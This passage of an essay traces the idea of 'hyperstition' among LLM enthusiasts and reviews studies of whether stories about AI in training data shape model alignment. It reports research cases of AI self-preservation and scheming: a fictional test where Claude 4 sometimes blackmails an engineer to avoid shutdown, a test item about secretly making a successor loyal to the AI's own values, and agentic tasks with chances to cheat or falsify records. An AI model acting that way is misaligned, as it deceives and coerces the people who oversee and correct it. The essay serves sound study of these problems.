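This still doesn't isolate the clause, because the first GPT-4o was playing a mysterious terminal and the second was presumably being a helpful assistant. Removing the terminal, the simulator and the truths that speak through it would probably make any model duller. The same commenter posted a third conversation, in which GPT-4o talked with a persona that spoke of breath and stillness. GPT-4o immediately replied in the same style, so it seems to have matched whatever register it was given.

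None of the comparisons so far changes only the words "hyperstition is necessary". The experiment that did so would be cheap. It would use the same two models, the same invitation and the same settings throughout, and vary only the terminal's system prompt:

| Terminal's system prompt | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Malhotra's full paragraph | The baseline |
| The paragraph without "hyperstition is necessary" | The effect of the clause |
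| The paragraph with "hysteresis is necessary" | Whether any rare word would do (this one is a term from physics) |
| "Assistant is in a CLI mood today" alone | The effect of everything else in the paragraph |

The scoring would have to ignore the word itself, or the experiment would only confirm that models repeat their prompts. Judges who didn't know which prompt a transcript came from could look for themes such as magic, apocalypse and Buddhism. It would also help to start with a fixed command, such as opening a README, and score the first reply separately. That reply shows the direct effect of the clause, before the explorer can amplify it.

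With 200 conversations for each prompt, the number Anthropic used, a researcher would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 64% in the share of conversations with occult themes. The researcher would probably miss a rise of three or four points. The result might hold only for the models tested, since the Claude models alone have changed so much.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for another sort of instruction, testing prompts that keep a model attending to its own processing against control prompts. The self-referential prompts reliably led models to describe subjective experience in the first person, and those descriptions were more alike across model families than the ones from any control. Ayrey's invitation to explore "the boundaries of your cognition" is much the same kind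 of prompt and may also have shaped the Backrooms conversations, so a full experiment should vary it as well.

### Hyperstition for composers

Nobody was testing the clause, but people had begun to use it in prompts for all kinds of tasks. The GitHub replication includes templates for conversations unrelated to world simulators, and several of them keep the word "hyperstition". Two models debating moral philosophy are told that "Hyperstition is necessary to let profound ideas emerge." Two models composing a fugue, who must also criticise each other harshly, are told that it is necessary "to ensure that you create something truly magnificent". In a template for an ASCII art gallery, hyperstition "fuels your creativity".

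Unlike Malhotra's sentence, this version has a capital letter and a full stop, and it gives the word a purpose. The word here means roughly "inspiration", and the instructions would make as much sense with "courage" in its place. The templates for mathematics and for a student questioning a professor omit it. In the only logged mathematics session, GPT-4o and Opus talk about fractals and stay on the subject, but they were also firmly instructed to do mathematics, so this session is no better a test of the word's effect than the others.

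GPT-4o once tried to define hyperstition, in December 2024, in a template about spirituality that asked the models to "foster hyperstition". It called hyperstition "the playful yet profound use of imaginative futures" and listed it under art and imagination, after virtual-reality meditation and an environmental scheme called eco-alchemy. It added that people could "bring forth" new forms of spiritual life by envisioning them, which is still recognisably the CCRU's idea.

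## How LLM whisperers took up the idea, and how it has been tested

By April 2024 people in San Francisco were holding a Hyperstition Night, which Latent Space describes as a hack night for WebSim at a venue called AGI House. WebSim was a hackathon project inspired by WorldSim. A user types any web address, and Claude writes a page to match. Rob Haisfield, one of WebSim's founders, told the guests that Malhotra's demonstration had introduced him to the "spellcraft side of prompt engineering". He showed them an invented Windows 95 version of the design program Figma that could draw rectangles, and suggested that they spend the evening altering each other's creations.

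The same month, Holly Elmore of Pause AI US, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, asked on X what janus was doing with Claude. Shanahan and Singler reproduce the replies. Janus wrote of making "reality bloom into a dream on the inside" and called this the fate of intelligence. Another user answered that it was entertainment, and a third accused janus of "engagement farming". Elmore complained of "mystery cult horror LARPing" (live-action role-play), but later came to like janus.

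Shanahan answered too, listing what he thought he and janus were both doing: studying an exotic mind-like artefact, stretching philosophical concepts, making performance art, having fun, and all of these at once. Janus replied that he was right "on all counts". The list doesn't include hyperstition, and Shanahan and Singler point out that it omits the aim of planting text for future models to learn from. But they suggest, as one interpretation, that janus may see reality as something new stories can rewrite.

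Janus's website has a collection of "prophecies" about AI, some of which janus says are apocryphal. One, about machine-made art, comes from a story called "Droodles and Shadows". Shanahan and Singler couldn't find the story anywhere else, so it may have been made up.

Others used the word more loosely. One LessWrong user, introducing a transcript of a July 2024 conversation with Google's Gemini, greeted the AI that would one day train on it and supposed that this AI was tired of "destructive hyperstition". The Alignment Forum's glossary page *Hyperstitions*, last updated on 6 December 2024, defines the word as "a self-fulfilling belief".

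The spread of the exact phrase "hyperstition is necessary" is poorly documented. People copied it inside prompts, and some reworded it in templates for other tasks, but there is no good dated example of anyone using it as a slogan outside a prompt. When people argued about the idea, they used the single word "hyperstition".

### Truth Terminal

The community's favourite example of a hyperstition is a cryptocurrency called GOAT, from October 2024. Shanahan and Singler give a short account of it:

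1. Pairs of Claude Opus instances produced long conversations. Some of the resulting material mixed prophecies about the end of the world with an old pornographic internet meme, as "the Great Goatse of Gnosis".
2. Andy Ayrey created Truth Terminal, a language model fine-tuned on this material. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller body of text.)
3. On X, Truth Terminal proposed "a new species of goatse" called Goatseus Maximus. It added that it would keep writing about it "until I manifest it into existence".
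4. An anonymous user of pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a coin, made one with that name.
5. Truth Terminal endorsed the coin.
6. Traders bought and promoted it. In little more than a week its market value passed $500 million.

The model wrote posts, and people did everything else. Truth Terminal's output had also called for a new species of meme, so the anonymous user, not the model, decided that the prophecy was about a coin. The $500 million is the price of one coin multiplied by the number of coins, which is far more than the holders could have got by selling them all.

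GOAT is still a fair example of a fiction that made itself real, because a memecoin's price depends on little except what people believe about it. It resembles Land's Jerusalem more than his cyberspace in this respect. Ayrey called the episode "a study in memetic contagion". The episode is weak evidence that a model can make other things real by writing about them, and no evidence about what future models will learn.

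### Stories as training data

Fiction can become fact more directly through language models, because they learn from text, including stories about AI. Shanahan and Singler call the hopeful version of this "alignment through hyperstition", where alignment means getting AI systems to act on human values and intentions. In their account, the stories in a model's training data determine which characters it can play. If people publish more fiction about benevolent AI, some of it will end up in future training sets, and models trained on it will be more likely to play benevolent characters. Those models will then write more such stories, which can be used to train later models.

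They count their own conversations as evidence that models already tend towards kindly roles. That is a generous reading, given how much Shanahan steered the conversations, and Claude also wrote plenty about destruction. They also notice that many LLM whisperers post menacing AI text, which seems unlikely to help make AI benevolent. One defence of the practice is that a model trained only on examples of good characters may be less capable, or may flip into the opposite character. The second possibility is known as the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi.

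The pessimistic version has become a research topic. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that models may behave badly partly because their training text describes AI as behaving badly. Post-training teaches a model that it is an AI assistant, but the model may fill in that character from earlier training text about AIs, including scientific papers on how they might deceive people and novels in which they kill everyone. Turner suggested keeping such text out of the training data, adding text about good AIs, or marking the bad examples so that the model learns them separately. He didn't treat the problem as established, and Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling it "pretty hypothetical".

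### The main experiment

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test by training models from scratch on different text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text.

One model got ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers replaced about 9% of the pretraining documents to remove most discussion of AI, along with villains such as HAL 9000. The other two got ordinary text plus roughly 1% synthetic documents in which AIs faced difficult choices. The AIs took the bad option in one model's documents and the good option in the other's. Other language models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots.

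To score misalignment, the researchers gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI's own values. The score is the percentage of times the model picks the bad action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt, half of which swap the order of the answers.

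| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The first column of results makes the method look better than it is. The researchers had generated, on average, more than 2,800 good-AI documents for each of those questions, so training had in effect prepared the model for them. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is more impressive, because the researchers generated no documents for those.

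Random guessing would score 50%. The ordinary model scored 45%, so it may have been close to guessing rather than consistently favouring treacherous answers. The extra bad documents raised the score only to about 50%, and they made no difference on the textbook questions. These results are much better evidence that good examples help than that bad ones harm, although the improvement from removing text about AI suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some damage.

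The effects weakened after post-training but did not disappear. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on good examples. Oddly, the model trained on extra bad documents now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, though they also found that some ways of adding bad examples caused a lasting increase in it. A forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that further fine-tuning on harmless data moved models back towards their earlier rates, so post-training may hide some of what a model learned first.

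### Larger models and harder tests

Choosing between two printed answers is very different from acting. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents to train a model the size of its o4-mini during midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. One copy got the good documents, one got the bad, and one got neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

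OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports that the models came out in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, with smaller gaps. The order did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversation, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. Results on one test favoured the bad documents. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, with chances to cheat or falsify records, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suspects that reading about misbehaviour of any kind makes the subject more prominent, which may help the model learn from later training.

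This is only a partial replication, because OpenAI used about a sixteenth as much synthetic text as Tice and colleagues and introduced it later. But the result casts some doubt on the hope that the moral of the story would determine how the model behaved.

Anthropic has had better results. In a fictional test, Claude 4 would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that because Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories when it had to act with tools in a dramatic situation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

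They then trained a model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. Misbehaviour fell significantly, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A larger set, which added other documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results.

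In a report of 11 May, The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments support a weaker claim, because they showed that stories portraying AI as good reduced the problem, but nobody removed the evil portrayals from Claude's pretraining data and trained it again. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas was more efficient than training on stories, and just 3 million tokens of them brought misbehaviour on these tests down to about zero.

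In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that later training can easily undo the effect. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained a model on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a fair-minded charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest option agreed. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the figure dropped to 13%. In conversation, the second model still endorsed the charter about as much as the first.

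The same study found that the documents helped even with rules the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. They raised the largest model's compliance with two such rules in the charter from 19% to 53%. That improvement shrank when the researchers replaced demonstrations of those two rules with descriptions. On this evidence, a story about an AI doing the right thing improves a model's behavior more than a document describing AIs as good, but a few contrary examples in fine-tuning can override both.

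### What nobody has tested

These experiments changed models' parameters by training on millions or billions of tokens. None of them tested the effect of a word in a prompt, which influences one conversation and leaves the parameters unchanged. "Hyperstition is necessary" could therefore be useless as an instruction even if hyperstition through training data works well.

No one has demonstrated the whole loop, in which a model's output reaches the web and then changes a new model's behaviour. Tice and colleagues came close, because they changed models' behaviour by training them on documents that other models had written. But they put those documents straight into the training data, in a quantity they chose. Text from the open web has to pass a company's filters, and is then mixed with everything else the company collects. Ayrey's site held about 200 conversations in April 2024. If each ran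 to 20,000 tokens, which is a guess, they came to 4 million tokens in all, less than a thousandth of what Tice and colleagues added.

A small amount of text can sometimes change what language models say. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes two obviously bogus papers about an invented eye condition, which academics posted on a preprint server in 2024. Language models later told users that the condition was real, though some may have looked it up rather than learned it in training. Nothing else on the web discussed the invented condition, whereas a new text about how AIs behave would compete with many others.

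### Novels for machines

Some people are writing for future models anyway. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a LessWrong collection, includes a suggestion to treat models as if they had stable preferences and "get this idea into the training data". A company called Hyperstition has released five thousand AI-written novels for use in training, and promises that the AI in them is friendly and "doesn't go evil in the third act".

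In the essay *Machining Friction*, an entrant in the company's spring 2026 fiction contest doubts that anyone would read them for pleasure. The entrant complains that AI fiction is "totally fine" and that every part of it is replaceable. ChatGPT had written a line about being "a democracy of ghosts", and the entrant had it produce eleven substitutes, including "a republic of voices", any of which would have worked. The company seems to agree about the quality, since the contest asked for systems that write good short stories without human editing.

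Dull prose may not matter for training, since Tice and colleagues used formulaic documents and those worked on the multiple-choice questions. Quantity shouldn't be the main difficulty either, because at 100,000 tokens per novel the collection would contain about 500 million tokens, or 35 times as much fiction as Anthropic used in its first experiment. The plots are a bigger worry, because a friendly companion who never faces a hard choice gives a model little to learn from. In Anthropic's experiments with chat data, explaining why an action was right also helped more than just showing it.

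It is also hard to predict how a text will affect a model just by reading it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to predict which fine-tuning datasets would cause misbehaviour. On a balanced set of cases, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. A purpose-built system reached 69.7%. The datasets contained questions and answers rather than novels, but novelists who expect cheerful writing to improve a model are probably overconfident.

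### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

If pessimistic writing about AI makes models behave worse, people who warn about AI might seem to be causing the problem. One commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* expected opponents to use the idea against them as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel". Another doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens, and a third wanted site owners to keep AI companies' scrapers away from such discussions. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* supplied the successor question in Tice and colleagues' test, considers pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and post-training much more important.

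Removing the text also has a drawback. A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* argued that most of the information about which AI actions are bad is in the discussions a filter would remove. A model that had never read about cheating on its training tasks might cheat less often at first. But if it stumbled on a way to cheat, it would be worse at recognising the problem and correcting itself.

The experiments give little support to suppression. In Tice and colleagues' tests, adding good examples while leaving the warnings in place worked far better than removing most text about AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Companies worried about the effect can add those examples and filter their own training data without asking anyone else to keep quiet.
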